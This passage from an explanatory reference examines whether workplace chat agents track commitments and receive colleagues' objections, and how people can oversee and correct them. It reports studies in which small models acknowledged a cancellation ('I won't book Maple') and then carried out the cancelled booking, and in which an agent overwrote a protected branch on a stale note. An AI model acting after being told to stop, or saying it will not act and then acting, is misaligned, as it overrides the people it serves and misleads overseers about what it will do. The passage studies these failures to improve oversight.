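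The merchant infers that the commitment is created as soon as it sends the quote, before the customer does, and the condition allows that. When the customer pays, it infers at once that the merchant owes the goods. The merchant doesn't infer this until the payment message arrives, so the two are briefly misaligned. The merchant then asks a shipper to send the goods, and the shipper notifies the customer but not the merchant. If the goods are on time, this does no harm. If they are late, the customer infers a violation and the merchant can't, because under this arrangement it never receives a message showing when the goods went out. King and colleagues call this permanent misalignment. The remedy is to forward the shipping notice to the merchant.

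In their next example, the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive. The customer infers that the merchant now owes the goods, but the merchant hasn't heard about the payment and has no reason to ship. The solution is again an extra message, with the customer forwarding the notice of payment. Given a list of commitments and messages, Tosca finds which forwarding messages are missing and adds them. King and colleagues prove that with these additions the parties can always get back into alignment. But somebody still has to send the messages, and the deadlines have to be much longer than the delays in delivering them.

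They also say that alignment would be trivial if the parties had a shared memory. A thread resembles a shared memory but is no use to an agent whose session has ended.

### A file and an objection that the agent never sees

Suppose Dana's agent tells Tom, "Once you post the refund log, I'll run the test on it within an hour." The agent's session ends a minute later, and nothing is set up to restart the agent when Tom posts the log.

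| Time | Event | What Tom infers | What the agent's messages support | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent makes the promise | Created | Created | Yes |
| 9:30 | Tom posts the log | Detached | Created | No |
| 10:30 | An hour has passed without a test | Violated | Created | No |

This case has the same structure as the escrow case, with Tom's file in place of the payment. Checking the alignment condition would reveal the problem at 9:30, an hour before the promise is broken. The same remedy would work, because subscribing the agent to the channel's messages would forward Tom's post to it.

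The shutdown is harder, because here the unread message should cancel an action:

| Time | Event | What Priya infers | What the agent's messages support | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent announces the shutdown | Created | Created | Yes |
| 10:40 | Priya reports the refunds | Expired, since there is now a problem | Created | Yes |
| 17:00 | The job goes off | Still expired, until she notices | Discharged | No |

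At 10:40 Priya expects less of the agent than its messages support, which the alignment condition allows. The condition is first violated at 17:00, when the agent regards the commitment as discharged and Priya doesn't yet. King and colleagues count a commitment as discharged if the debtor performs the action, even if the commitment's own condition never came true. So a message at 17:01 saying that the job is now off would restore alignment, with the refunds still stopped. The alignment condition protects creditors from a debtor who does too little, so it doesn't help Priya, who needs protection from an agent that does too much.

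The result changes if we read the post as containing a second promise: "If somebody reports a problem before 17:00, I'll leave the job running." Priya's reply then detaches that promise, just as Tom's file detached his. She infers that the agent now owes it to her to leave the job running, but the agent's messages don't support this, so the two are misaligned from 10:40. At 17:00 she infers a violation. The alignment condition therefore covers the running example only if the operator treats "unless there is a problem" as a separate commitment not to act, written out with its own trigger.

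Tosca also has a rule for exceptions. In King and colleagues' example, a shipment counts as delivered unless the merchant reports damage within five units of time, and the rule ensures that the damage report can reach the shipper. If we write Priya's objection as this kind of exception, the rules produce the missing message, which forwards her objection to the agent, even though the alignment condition, strictly applied, doesn't require it at 10:40. Tosca has no event for a creditor releasing the debtor, such as Tom writing that he no longer needs the test.

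### Cancellations that the agent did read

Delivering the cancellation may not be enough. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with *Empty Commitments*, tested this in simulated company channels. In a typical episode, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Later she cancels. After some unrelated messages, another program announces that the agenda is final. The assistant takes a turn after every message, so it reads them all.

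Some models carried out a promised action even after the person they had promised it to cancelled it directly. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did so in 69 percent of runs, two other small models in 39 percent, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna in 8 percent. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The transcripts show a small model replying "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then booking the room a few messages later, once the agenda was final.

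Larger models failed differently. Without a rule about who may cancel a promise, they often dropped one when any colleague told them to. Deciding who may cancel is a separate problem from keeping track of what the agent has been told. A polite acknowledgement at 10:41, at least from a small model, would have given Priya only weak evidence that the job would stay on.

### Facts that later events overtake

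Suppose an engineer posts in the channel at 14:00 that the payment provider now rejects duplicate charges. The message doesn't mention the retry job, and nobody replies to the agent's 10:00 post. But the agent's claim that the job is causing double charges is now false, and the reason for the shutdown no longer applies.

The staleness here is hard to detect because nobody contradicted the agent. *STALE* (2026) points out that later evidence often makes an earlier claim invalid without directly negating it. Searching the thread for objections would miss the 14:00 message. The agent would have to work out that a change at the payment provider affects what it said about a job in its own company. The memory system in *STALE* checks for such indirect effects. It marks an old item as stale if it can show that the item no longer holds, and as unknown if it can only show that relying on it is unsafe.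 "Unknown" would be a sensible label for the agent's claim from 14:00 until somebody checks whether the double charges have stopped.

A factual claim doesn't promise any action, so the five states don't apply to it, but it can still lead an agent to act. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent with an outdated note that a branch (a line of development in a shared program) isn't protected against overwriting. The agent then overwrites the protected branch. The failure began when the agent relied on the note, so *StateWise* has the agent verify the facts behind an action, save any correction and plan again before it changes anything outside itself. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly singles out a benchmark in which agents have to treat the history of earlier sessions as something that may need checking.

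### Expiry dates, rereading and shared records

An expiry date is the simplest remedy, because both parties can tell when it has passed without a message from the other. The agent could have written that the shutdown would lapse at noon unless somebody on the payments team confirmed it. Refunds would then have continued even if the agent never read Priya's reply. But if nobody confirmed, the double charges would have continued too. An expiry date suits plans where wrongly doing nothing is safer than wrongly acting, and it isn't obvious that this is one of them.

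An expiry date on the agent's offer doesn't help much with Tom's file. If the offer lapsed at 10:00 and Tom posted the log at 9:30, the agent's messages would suggest that the offer had expired, even though Tom had replied in time and was waiting for his test. Approvals need expiry dates too. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies systems in which a language model approves an action, but conditions change before the action runs and the approval no longer fits. How long an approval should last depends on how fast the facts behind it change. An approval might last an hour for a payment incident and weeks for renaming a folder.

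Rereading the thread just before acting can still fail if something changes between the check and the action. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, on a database that another program could change at the same time. When they timed the other program's change to fall between the check and the write, 45.5 percent of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When the check and the write happened in the same step, no writes were unsafe under the conditions the researchers had specified.

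That is a deliberate worst case. If Dana's agent rereads the thread at 16:59, it will miss only objections posted in the last minute, so it would have seen Priya's, which had been there for over six hours. Because the thread and the scheduler are separate systems, Dana probably can't eliminate the gap between rereading and acting, but she can make it short.

It also matters what the check looks for. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds on changes that were harmless to the planned action:

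| The check stops the action if | Harmless changes that stopped it |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% |
| A condition that matters for safety no longer holds | 0% |

In Dana's thread, a rule to stop if anyone has posted since 10:00 would be safe, but even a "thanks!" from Tom would stop the agent and leave the double charges running. A rule to stop if particular conditions fail is more precise, but somebody has to think of the conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their list didn't cover, and all five got through. Refunds might well have been missing from Dana's list, since her agent was looking for billing faults. A language model that reads the replies could recognise a problem that nobody had listed, though it could also misjudge one.

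Ordinary software should keep track of which message the agent read last. In 43.7 percent of its proposals in the same tests, one small model wrote down a different version number from the one it had just seen. Some unsafe writes got past checks that relied on the models' numbers, but none got past checks that used the software's own record.

An agent also has to check the right source. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a store of intentions, each marked pending, done or cancelled, and notes that an agent can't evaluate a condition that depends on an inbox or a dashboard until it queries that source. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, measured how well agents do this over a simulated week with 81 delayed tasks, some of which changed or disappeared. Some of the relevant news was in channels that the agents saw only if they chose to look.

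The best setup, which let the agent decide whether to have regular reminders to check, scored 65.1 percent on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and wrongly performed ones. The setup with a to-do list scored 62.8 percent and led to the fewest wrong actions among the competitive setups. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes were best for catching changes of plan, but they led to many wrong actions and brought the score down to 57.8 percent. Even with those reminders, agents completed only 15.8 percent of the tasks that depended on a hidden channel other than the clock. The models are at least a generation old, but regularly reminding an agent to check still doesn't ensure that it opens the right thread, so an instruction to reread should include the thread's address.

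The remaining remedy is a record of open commitments. Wei and colleagues gave five of their models a ledger to record each promise, who it was owed to, and its status. The models then rarely carried out a promise after a valid cancellation. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 67 to 6 percent, counting cancellations by the person owed the promise or by someone that person had named. Only Llama-3.1-8B still failed to follow its own entries fairly often.

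The ledger has to include each promise's status. When given a record that listed only the promise and the person owed, three models became more likely to act on cancelled promises, because the record still showed them as open. An out-of-date record can therefore be worse than none. When the models had the ledger but no rule about who may cancel a promise, they recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them in 42 to 85 percent of the runs where such a person tried. With both the ledger and a rule, gpt-6-luna handled 83 percent of cases correctly, compared with 49 percent with the rule alone.

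That ledger belongs to the agent, whereas *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that gives both parties a record. When one agent delegates work to another, they agree on numbered terms, and a change takes effect only when both have accepted the new version. The delegating agent must monitor the work until the commitment ends. Teams that used this mechanism did better than other teams of agents, by up to 18.7 points on one set of tasks. But updates go only to the parties concerned, and all the parties are agents. Priya hadn't delegated the work or agreed to the terms, so under these rules nobody would have sent her the record or accepted a change from her.

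In the running example, the record would have to be somewhere colleagues can see and edit, such as a pinned channel message reading "Retry job off at 17:00. Status: open." Priya could change the status to "on hold", and the 17:00 task would read it before doing anything. Even a bare command with no language model can check one field. This would work even after the agent's session had ended, and Priya wouldn't have to wonder whether anyone had read her reply. The record would not reflect the 14:00 message from the payment provider unless somebody noticed the connection and updated the entry. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested a record that people outside the agreement could edit, so it is unclear whether busy colleagues would keep one up to date.

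## Being a member, reading, and being on duty

Few channels have a pinned record of open plans. A colleague who wants to know whether an objection will reach an agent usually has to go by the agent's name in the member list and its earlier posts. These look the same in four different states:

| State | What it means | How it can hold without the next |
|---|---|---|
| Member | The agent's account can see the channel and post in it | The agent acts only on mentions, so other messages never reach a model |
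| Reading | New messages enter a model's input without anyone mentioning the agent | Someone added the agent a month ago for one question, and nobody has given it a job there since |
| On duty | Someone entitled to do so has made the agent responsible for answering a certain kind of message | The agent has to answer objections about billing but can't change the scheduler |
| Able to answer | The agent has the information, tools and permissions to settle the matter | – |

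Priya needs the last three. If an agent reads her message but has no duty to answer, it may stay silent without doing anything wrong. An agent that is on duty but can't cancel the 17:00 task could at least tell her to find Dana, which would have helped her a good deal at 10:41.

An agent may read messages in a channel without being a member of it. Claude Tag, the agent that people call into Slack threads, can search public channels it hasn't joined, according to Anthropic. An agent can also be on duty without reading. Dana's agent invited objections until 17:00, so colleagues had reason to think somebody had the job of receiving them, but the agent stopped reading after a minute.

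A duty is clearest when somebody has assigned it. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that for several months Claude Tag has been the company's first responder when the system that automatically builds, tests and releases its software fails. It typically posts a first analysis within 15 minutes. In one case, an engineer asked it about some missing tests, and it traced them to a feature that had gone live that morning and found that the feature was safe to switch off. The engineer asked a colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude reported that the error rate was back to normal. Engineers there can know which events the agent is supposed to respond to, which they couldn't tell from its channel membership alone.

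### What Claude Tag reads and when it stops

Claude Tag was still in public beta on 2 December 2026, and Anthropic's rules for it as of that date may change. Under those rules, Claude by default reads the channels it belongs to. It always responds when mentioned, and it may respond to a new top-level message without a mention if it judges that a reply is warranted. Once it has joined a thread, it follows the replies and may answer them without another mention.

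After enough messages, or more than 10 days of inactivity, Claude stops reading the channel's top-level messages and any threads it hasn't joined, without posting a notice. It still receives replies in threads it has joined, and it starts reading the rest again when someone mentions it in the channel.

In October, Anthropic put the message limit at about 100 top-level messages since Claude last posted or replied in the channel. Claude reaches this limit fastest in the busiest channels. In an incident channel with 25 top-level messages an hour, an agent that last posted at 10:00 would stop reading at about 14:00. In a channel that nobody uses over a two-week holiday, the ten-day limit applies instead, and the first message afterwards may go unread.

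People mute busy channels too, and they don't announce it. But colleagues usually have some idea of who pays attention to what, and Priya could phone a person who had muted the channel.

The rules changed several times in five months. In July, according to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude turned off its own unprompted replies in channels where it no longer had anything to respond to. In August, Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) described it as going "to sleep" in such channels. By October, Anthropic's documentation described an agent that stopped reading. Someone who had learned the July rule could reasonably think that a quiet agent was still reading, and nothing in the channel would have shown them otherwise.

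When Claude is reading a channel, it can reply to a message, start longer work in a thread, pass the message to work already in progress, or stay silent. Until August, a small classifier made a yes-or-no decision about each message separately. Now the model also considers the rest of the channel, its memory and any standing instructions. Anthropic reports a roughly 30 percent improvement in deciding when to respond, but it doesn't give the error rate before or after, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude still stays silent when it should speak.

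Passing a message on can be the right decision and still look like neglect. Suppose Priya posts a top-level message about the refunds. Claude connects it with the retry job and passes it to the session preparing the shutdown, and that session drops the plan without telling her. Priya sees no reply, just as she would if Claude had stopped reading the channel the day before.

### Which objections get through

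The table applies the published rules to different ways of objecting:

| How a colleague objects | Does the objection reach Claude? |
|---|---|
| Reply in a thread Claude has joined, without a mention | Yes, even after Claude has stopped reading the channel, unless someone has told it to stop following the thread |
| New top-level message, without a mention | Only while Claude is still reading the channel |
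| Reply in a thread Claude hasn't joined, without a mention | Only while Claude is still reading the channel |
| Any of these with "@Claude" in the original message | Yes, and Claude will respond |
| "@Claude" added later by editing the message | The edit triggers no response, though in a thread with a session Claude receives a note of the change |
| Reply under a message that Claude posted from another channel | Not the session that sent the message |
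| Reply from someone whose role doesn't allow them to use Claude, in a thread that an allowed colleague started | Yes, but only as context that Claude doesn't act on |
| Any message in a channel that includes guests | Not unless an administrator has allowed it |
| Any message in a channel shared with another company | No |

If Dana's agent had been Claude Tag and Dana had given it the task in the same thread, Priya's 10:40 reply would have reached it without a mention. That is much better than an agent that ends its session and can't receive replies. Priya still might not have gotten an answer, because Claude "may" reply in a thread it has joined, but isn't certain to.

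But Dana might well have given Claude the task in her own team's channel and asked it to announce the shutdown in the public one. Claude would then have posted a new message there, and according to Anthropic's documentation, replies under such a message don't reach the session that received the request. Priya would naturally have objected under the announcement, and the session that had the shutdown plan would not have received her objection.

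Claude adds a line under any message it posts outside the conversation where it got the request, which gives Priya some help. If the request came from a thread, the line links to that thread and names the person who last addressed Claude there. Priya could then contact Dana, or object in the original thread if she has access to it. But if Tom had asked Claude a side question there just before it posted, the line would name Tom instead of Dana.

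If Priya's role doesn't allow her to use Claude, Anthropic's rules let Claude read her reply but not act on it. If she mentions Claude, only she sees a notice explaining this. Tom would see only that she had asked Claude directly, and might be even more confident that Claude was handling the matter.

Even a mention may not show Claude the whole dispute. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, in July Claude received at most the first 50 messages of a thread when someone mentioned it partway through. Suppose Priya's objection was the seventieth message in a thread that Claude hadn't joined, and Tom later wrote "@Claude, have you seen this?" Claude would have answered Tom without receiving Priya's objection. The October documentation says only that Claude gets "a window" of the thread, which excludes replies from other bots. It still advises people to repeat anything critical, so Tom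 should have copied Priya's objection into his message.

Claude can also lose the context of its earlier work. A separate session handles the channel's top-level messages, and a new one replaces it after about an hour without activity in the channel or its threads. The new session can read the channel's history and saved notes but doesn't carry over what the old one was working on. If Priya posts a top-level objection to a plan after a gap that long, she may get a prompt answer from a session that has to reconstruct the plan.

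### Mention-only or reading everything

Other products have different rules for when an agent stops reading a thread. Gumloop, which also makes agents for Slack, lets customers choose between an agent that responds only to mentions, the default, and one that responds to every reply in a thread. With the second setting, the agent switches a thread to mention-only once three different people have written in it, according to Gumloop's *Why Does My Agent Respond to Every Message in a Slack Thread*, last updated in March 2026. The switch is permanent, and the agent announces it in the thread with a notice that ends "I will now only respond when mentioned directly with @."

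The rule keeps the agent out of conversations between people, but it can also stop the agent from responding just as more people object to its plan. If one person questions the plan in a thread and two others join because they share the worry, the agent stops responding to all three unless they mention it. The notice makes up for much of this because anyone who reads it knows what to type, whereas Claude Tag gives its colleagues no such warning when it stops reading the channel. But if the agent was on the default setting from the start, it posts no notice, because nothing has changed.

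Guru's *Tune how your Slack agent joins the conversation channel by channel* gives much the same advice as Workato: full responses in question channels and mention-only in busier ones. This works if people object in a channel where the agent responds fully. But a plan to switch off a payment job belongs in a busy operational channel, where the agent would not respond to an objection unless it was mentioned.

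WorkOS, a software company, runs more than 80 agents in its own Slack and sells a product called Atlas for setting up such agents. Its *Putting an agent in a shared thread makes it a colleague* (27 August 2026) argues that adding an agent to a channel doesn't assign it a job there. One person invites the agent once, usually for one purpose, and the agent may still be a member weeks after everyone has forgotten that purpose. WorkOS takes seriously the objection that the invitation does seem to come with a request, since somebody often writes "let's get the agent in here to look at this" just before adding it.

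An agent that treats membership as a standing assignment may act on a three-week-old thread that everybody else considers closed. One that treats membership as meaning nothing may sit in a channel for three months while the team assumes it is on duty. Reading can also go wrong in both directions. WorkOS calls mention-only "the honest default" but points out that such an agent will let a problem scroll past. An agent that answers everything interrupts people until they learn to work around it.

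Continuous reading has another drawback. An agent that reads a thread takes in everything there, including information nobody meant to give it, and if it has a memory, it may carry that information into other conversations. WorkOS considers adding an agent to a channel a bigger data-sharing decision than adding a contractor, because the agent may be connected to far more systems.

A vendor made these observations in its own offices and didn't count how often either mistake happened. The distinction is still persuasive, partly because people make it too. For example, being in the payments channel doesn't make Tom responsible for payments. The case of "let's get the agent in here" can be settled by treating the invitation as an assignment to that one task, which ends when the task is done.

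WorkOS proposes testing whether you can tell from an agent's configuration if it is on duty in a channel. Dana could apply this test, but Priya can't see the configuration. Colleagues would need to see the duty stated in the channel, for example as "answers questions about the retry job until Friday, then ask Dana". An end date would keep the statement from becoming a stale commitment itself.

### When an agent that reads should speak

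An agent could read every message and respond to only a few, which would avoid the worst of both settings. Its usefulness would then depend on how well it chooses when to respond. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test of this called PITCH.

For the study, 89 people held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. Each group talked for 15 to 25 minutes about a research topic or about a trip or event they were planning. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 messages with facts that would have helped, such as evidence for a claim or details of train services. Members of each group then marked the ideal point for each message and the range of acceptable points, or said that it shouldn't appear at all. For 77 percent of the messages, at least one point was acceptable to everyone in the group, but they all chose the same ideal point for only 30 percent.

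The researchers then gave the messages to 15 AI models. In the live version, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message. It could not reverse a decision later. In the hindsight version, it saw the whole conversation before choosing.

| Who chose, and how | Chose someone's ideal point | Chose a point someone found acceptable |
|---|---|---|
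| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, live, but seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, with hindsight | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When models decided live, 46.4 percent of their choices were too early for everyone in the group, and only 1.0 percent were too late for everyone. The lay people, who hadn't taken part in the conversations, were too early 39.7 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues report the same lay percentages for 192 placements in their main text and for 331 in an appendix, so the small difference between lay people and models is uncertain. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose an ideal point 32.8 percent of the time, more often than the lay people did.

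Models seem to speak too early because they look for relevance. They gave the message's fit with the current topic as a reason in 92.8 percent of their explanations for posting, and considered waiting in only 0.14 percent. The risk also adds up when a model can speak after every turn. A model with a 3 percent chance of speaking too soon at each turn will have done so by the twentieth turn in 46 percent of conversations.

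PITCH tests facts that an agent volunteers, not its replies to objections. Replies are probably easier to time, because an objection calls for an answer. Wang and colleagues noticed that participants tended to agree when a message had an obvious anchor, such as someone asking how much a bus costs, and Priya's reply directly under the post is such an anchor. A tendency to speak early also does less harm in replies, since few people mind a quick answer to an objection. The agent would have more trouble recognising an objection that doesn't look like one, such as a top-level message asking who handles refunds on Thursdays.

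Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, studied whether agents notice that a group needs help. They list eight kinds of breakdown in group work, including a forgotten constraint, a discussion that goes in circles, and a commitment the group makes before dealing with the risks. The last fits the retry job well. In their method, the model first diagnoses whether there is a breakdown worth interrupting for, then either stays silent or follows instructions written for that kind of breakdown.

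They tested it on 3,244 moments from software discussions, meetings and invented conversations. Half of the moments were labelled as calling for a message and half for silence. The labels came mostly from AI models, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. With the method, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still spoke at 39.3 percent of the moments labelled for silence. When another model was used to judge its decisions at those moments, only 10.4 percent were marked as wrong. Even that rate could be a nuisance in real channels. If two messages out of 200 in a day need an answer, an agent that misjudges 10.4 percent of the other 198 makes about 21 mistakes.

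For objections, the wrong silences matter more. The judge rejected the agent's silence in 4.7 percent of the moments labelled for speaking. Yang and colleagues' examples include an unanswered request for clarification and an unresolved challenge to closing an issue, which is very close to an unanswered objection. The 4.7 percent may be too low. The judge accepted 83.5 percent of the agent's silences at these moments, so the agent was silent in about 28 percent of them. People might have accepted fewer of its silences, especially people waiting for an answer.

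How much unprompted talk a group will accept from an agent depends on the quality of the talk. Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, added an agent called Koala to Slack channels where 18 IBM employees brainstormed in groups of three. Thirteen of them preferred the version that spoke only when someone addressed it. The version that decided when to speak overwhelmed people. One participant compared it to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others", and another told it to "leave the rest to us, ok?"

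Nine months later, 14 of the same people tried an improved Koala with a newer model and a settings panel. They rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, and no group set the agent to speak only when addressed. So the earlier preference for mention-only was probably a reaction to a clumsy agent and may not hold for a better one. But each brainstorm lasted three minutes, with everybody watching the channel. In a work thread, where people come and go all day, an unprompted message interrupts less but is easier to miss.

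An agent that reads the thread can still miss messages that arrive while it is writing. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an agent that played 21 games of Mafia, a party game of hidden roles, in a group chat with people. The agent decides whether to speak, composes a message, and then waits about one second per word before posting, to imitate typing. Messages that arrive in the meantime don't change what it posts. For its average message of eleven words, this period lasts at least eleven seconds. A workplace agent has no reason to imitate typing, but one that spends ten minutes on an investigation could miss messages for much longer unless it checks for new ones before it posts.

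The same agent is instructed to speak only when necessary if it has been speaking more than the average participant. This rule suits a game in which talkative players attract suspicion, but it would suit Dana's agent less, because an agent that has just posted a long analysis and a plan has spoken more than average just when objections start to arrive.

### What status signals are worth

Colleagues have to rely on the signals that an agent leaves in the thread, and these differ a good deal in what they show:

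| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji reaction | Some program has received the message | Whether anything will follow |
| Working indicator | The agent has picked up the message | Whether the work will finish, and whether the agent will see later objections |
| Checklist that the agent edits as it works | How far the work has got | Whether the agent has considered a particular objection |
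| "Active" or "standby" label | Roughly whether the agent is handling the conversation | What the product means by the word |
| "Only responds to mentions" notice | How to get the agent's attention | Whether people who join later will see the notice |
| "Not monitoring replies" notice with a name | Whom to tell instead | Whether that person is available |

A reaction is the weakest of these signals, as the teams that used Google's Team Agent found. A working indicator is better evidence because it shows a run has started. According to Anthropic, the indicator at the bottom of a thread means Claude has picked up the message. But neither signal guarantees a reply, and the troubleshooting documentation has an entry headed "Claude reacted or started thinking, then never replied".

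A quick acknowledgement has the same limitation. Since August, Claude has acknowledged requests within seconds. Before then, it was silent for the first minute, and people didn't know whether it had received them. A quick acknowledgement would tell Priya that her message had arrived, but not that the agent had considered the refunds. Wei and colleagues found small models that acknowledged a cancellation and then carried out the cancelled action.

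The checklist is informative, but people have to go and look at it. Claude edits the same message as it completes each step, and Slack sends no notifications for edits, so the thread can seem frozen while the work continues. Anthropic advises users to open a quiet thread and look for newly ticked items. In July, it assured them that news of any trouble would arrive "as a reply, not as silence". By October, it said that Claude "usually" reports trouble, and that people should treat a thread as stuck if it stays silent well past the time the task should need. The later advice is more useful, though Priya would have to know how long the task should take.

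One advantage of labels is that people can see them before they write anything. Yip, in *Manage AI agent sessions in Inbox with Human-AI Conversation Control*, describes a customer-service product that shows staff whether an AI agent is active or on standby in a conversation. Labelling each conversation separately makes sense because an agent can follow one thread and ignore another. But the labels have no standard vocabulary. In Slack's usage, an "active" agent is idle, so a colleague who took the word to mean "working on it" would be waiting for work that wasn't happening.

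Claude Tag's display name used to carry a similar label. According to Anthropic, in July a reply from its general presence in a channel appeared under "Claude", while a reply from a session working on a task appeared under "Claude" with a description in brackets, such as "debugging a failing deploy". If the 10:00 post had carried such a description, Priya would have known that it came from a particular task, but not whether the task was still running.

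The most direct signal would be a notice in the post itself, such as "This agent won't see replies. If you object, message Dana before 17:00." Priya would have read it just as she was deciding where to object. No known study tests whether such notices work. A participant in Houde and colleagues' study doubted that announcements of changed settings would reach everyone, because in larger groups "a lot of people don't read every message that comes through". That doubt applies more to Gumloop's notice, which is a separate message in the middle of a thread, than to a line inside the post people are answering.

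Such a line can still fail. If every automated post ends with the same sentence, people will stop reading it, as they do with the small print under company emails. It can also become false when the operator changes the settings. Worse, an operator might treat it as permission to ignore objections. Dana would still owe Priya an answer, and Priya would just learn from the notice where to ask for it. If the notice gave no name, she would learn only that replying in the thread was useless.

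A notice that appears in response to a message is harder to overlook. According to Anthropic, when an owner has switched Claude Tag off for a channel, mentioning it there produces a notice that it is disabled. For agents that post and stop, a simple program with no language model could similarly answer each reply under the agent's post with "The agent isn't reading this thread. Dana is responsible for it." Priya would have learned at 10:40 that her objection hadn't reached the agent, and Tom would have learned that nobody was dealing with it yet. The program could also forward Priya's message to Dana.

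## What colleagues need in order to correct an agent they do not run

A notice like that would have sent Priya to Dana, who may never have known that the retry job also issues refunds.

Oversight by colleagues is the ability of people other than the operator to notice, question, correct or stop what an agent does. It matters because the person who knows what a change will break often works in another team, and because other people may have to live with the result. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of an agent changing a colleague's code, cancelling another passenger's travel, and editing a shared record. In each case, the person who needs the mistake corrected may not be the one who gave the agent permission.

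### Why not leave it to the operator

Leaving all this to Dana would be simpler. She set the task, and she can read the agent's log and cancel the shutdown without consulting anyone. If she checks the agent's work properly, perhaps nobody else needs to be involved.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an agent they run themselves. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, and in two of the tasks the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants had the full list of requirements, could run the code on their own examples, and knew that the checks covered only the basics. They fixed 28 of 71 of these faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

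Skill helped, but even the seven advanced programmers missed about 43 percent of the faults, and people who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. Time on the task was a much better guide than confidence to whether someone fixed the fault. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

Participants did much better when the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. A colleague's objection resembles that comment because it shows the operator where to look. A general reminder to be careful would probably help less. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

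Outside the laboratory, many operators look at the result after the agent has finished. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3 percent of software practitioners reported doing this, and 69.2 percent reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents as they worked. People tended to supervise the agent less closely as they grew more confident in it. One interviewee felt that watching too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". If Dana had waited for her agent to finish, she would not have looked at the result until after 17:00.

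The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring. They did a good deal of oversight beforehand, by revising plans with their agents and configuring the agents to avoid particular mistakes. This often takes less effort than monitoring, but it only guards against mistakes the operator can foresee.

These studies show that operators miss things, but none of them tested whether a colleague would catch what the operator missed. The case for listening to Priya is simply that Priya knew about the refunds and Dana didn't. Dana could have studied the agent's plan for an hour without learning about them.

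### Four conditions for a correction to work

The following conditions are this reference's own analysis, not a published standard. A colleague can correct an agent if:

1. The colleague can tell who runs the agent and whether it is reading.
2. The colleague's message reaches the agent or a person responsible for it.
3. The message can change the action before the action takes effect.
4. The colleague can see what became of the message.

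Meeting only some of these isn't enough. If Dana's phone had shown her Priya's reply at 16:58, while she was in a meeting, the message would have reached the right person too late. If Dana had cancelled the task at 11:00 without telling anyone, the refunds would have been safe, but Priya might have spent the afternoon trying to prevent a shutdown that was no longer going to happen. A message that reaches only the agent does little good unless the agent can cancel the task or alert somebody who can.

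Timing matters most for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent asks about an irreversible action after taking it, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts the question as notification, not control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that reviewing payments, emails to outsiders and changes to live databases afterwards isn't enough if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Dana's shutdown is less serious, because she could switch the job back on at 17:30 and probably send the missing refunds late.

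*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends tracing which of an agent's planned actions depend on each other, so that the agent can hold one and continue with the rest. Dana's agent could leave the retry job running while it keeps looking for the cause of the double charges.

A public thread helps colleagues oversee an agent, but it isn't enough by itself. The agent announced its plan in the channel, where Priya read it and anyone could read her objection. If the agent had told only Dana, Priya might have first heard about the shutdown from angry customers. But her question didn't reach anyone who could act on it, and the refunds stopped. Tom wrote nothing because he could see in the thread that somebody had already objected.

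Shi and DiFranzo found a similar imbalance in published descriptions of agents. They examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which functions each one clearly described. Thirty-seven made clear how the agent's actions were recorded, and 30 made clear that those actions affected other people. Only six made clear where somebody could step in before an important action. Two described a way to undo or repair the effects, and one described a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed, though that one was about contestable AI in general, not a particular agent.

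These counts are rough because one person did most of the classifying, many more documents described such functions partially, and a product may have controls that its public description leaves out. Still, the public description is often all a colleague knows about an agent. Shi and DiFranzo also point out that a colleague whose file an agent has changed can comment on the code proposal, but that public documents rarely give that colleague any rights, response times or remedy. The ghosting figures suggest that some reviewers' comments on agents' proposals go unanswered.

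Colleagues who can see a plan but can't stop it may also get blamed for it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning by the legal scholar Fink that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone held responsible for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. Tom and Priya could be blamed this way if someone later pointed out that they had both read the post.

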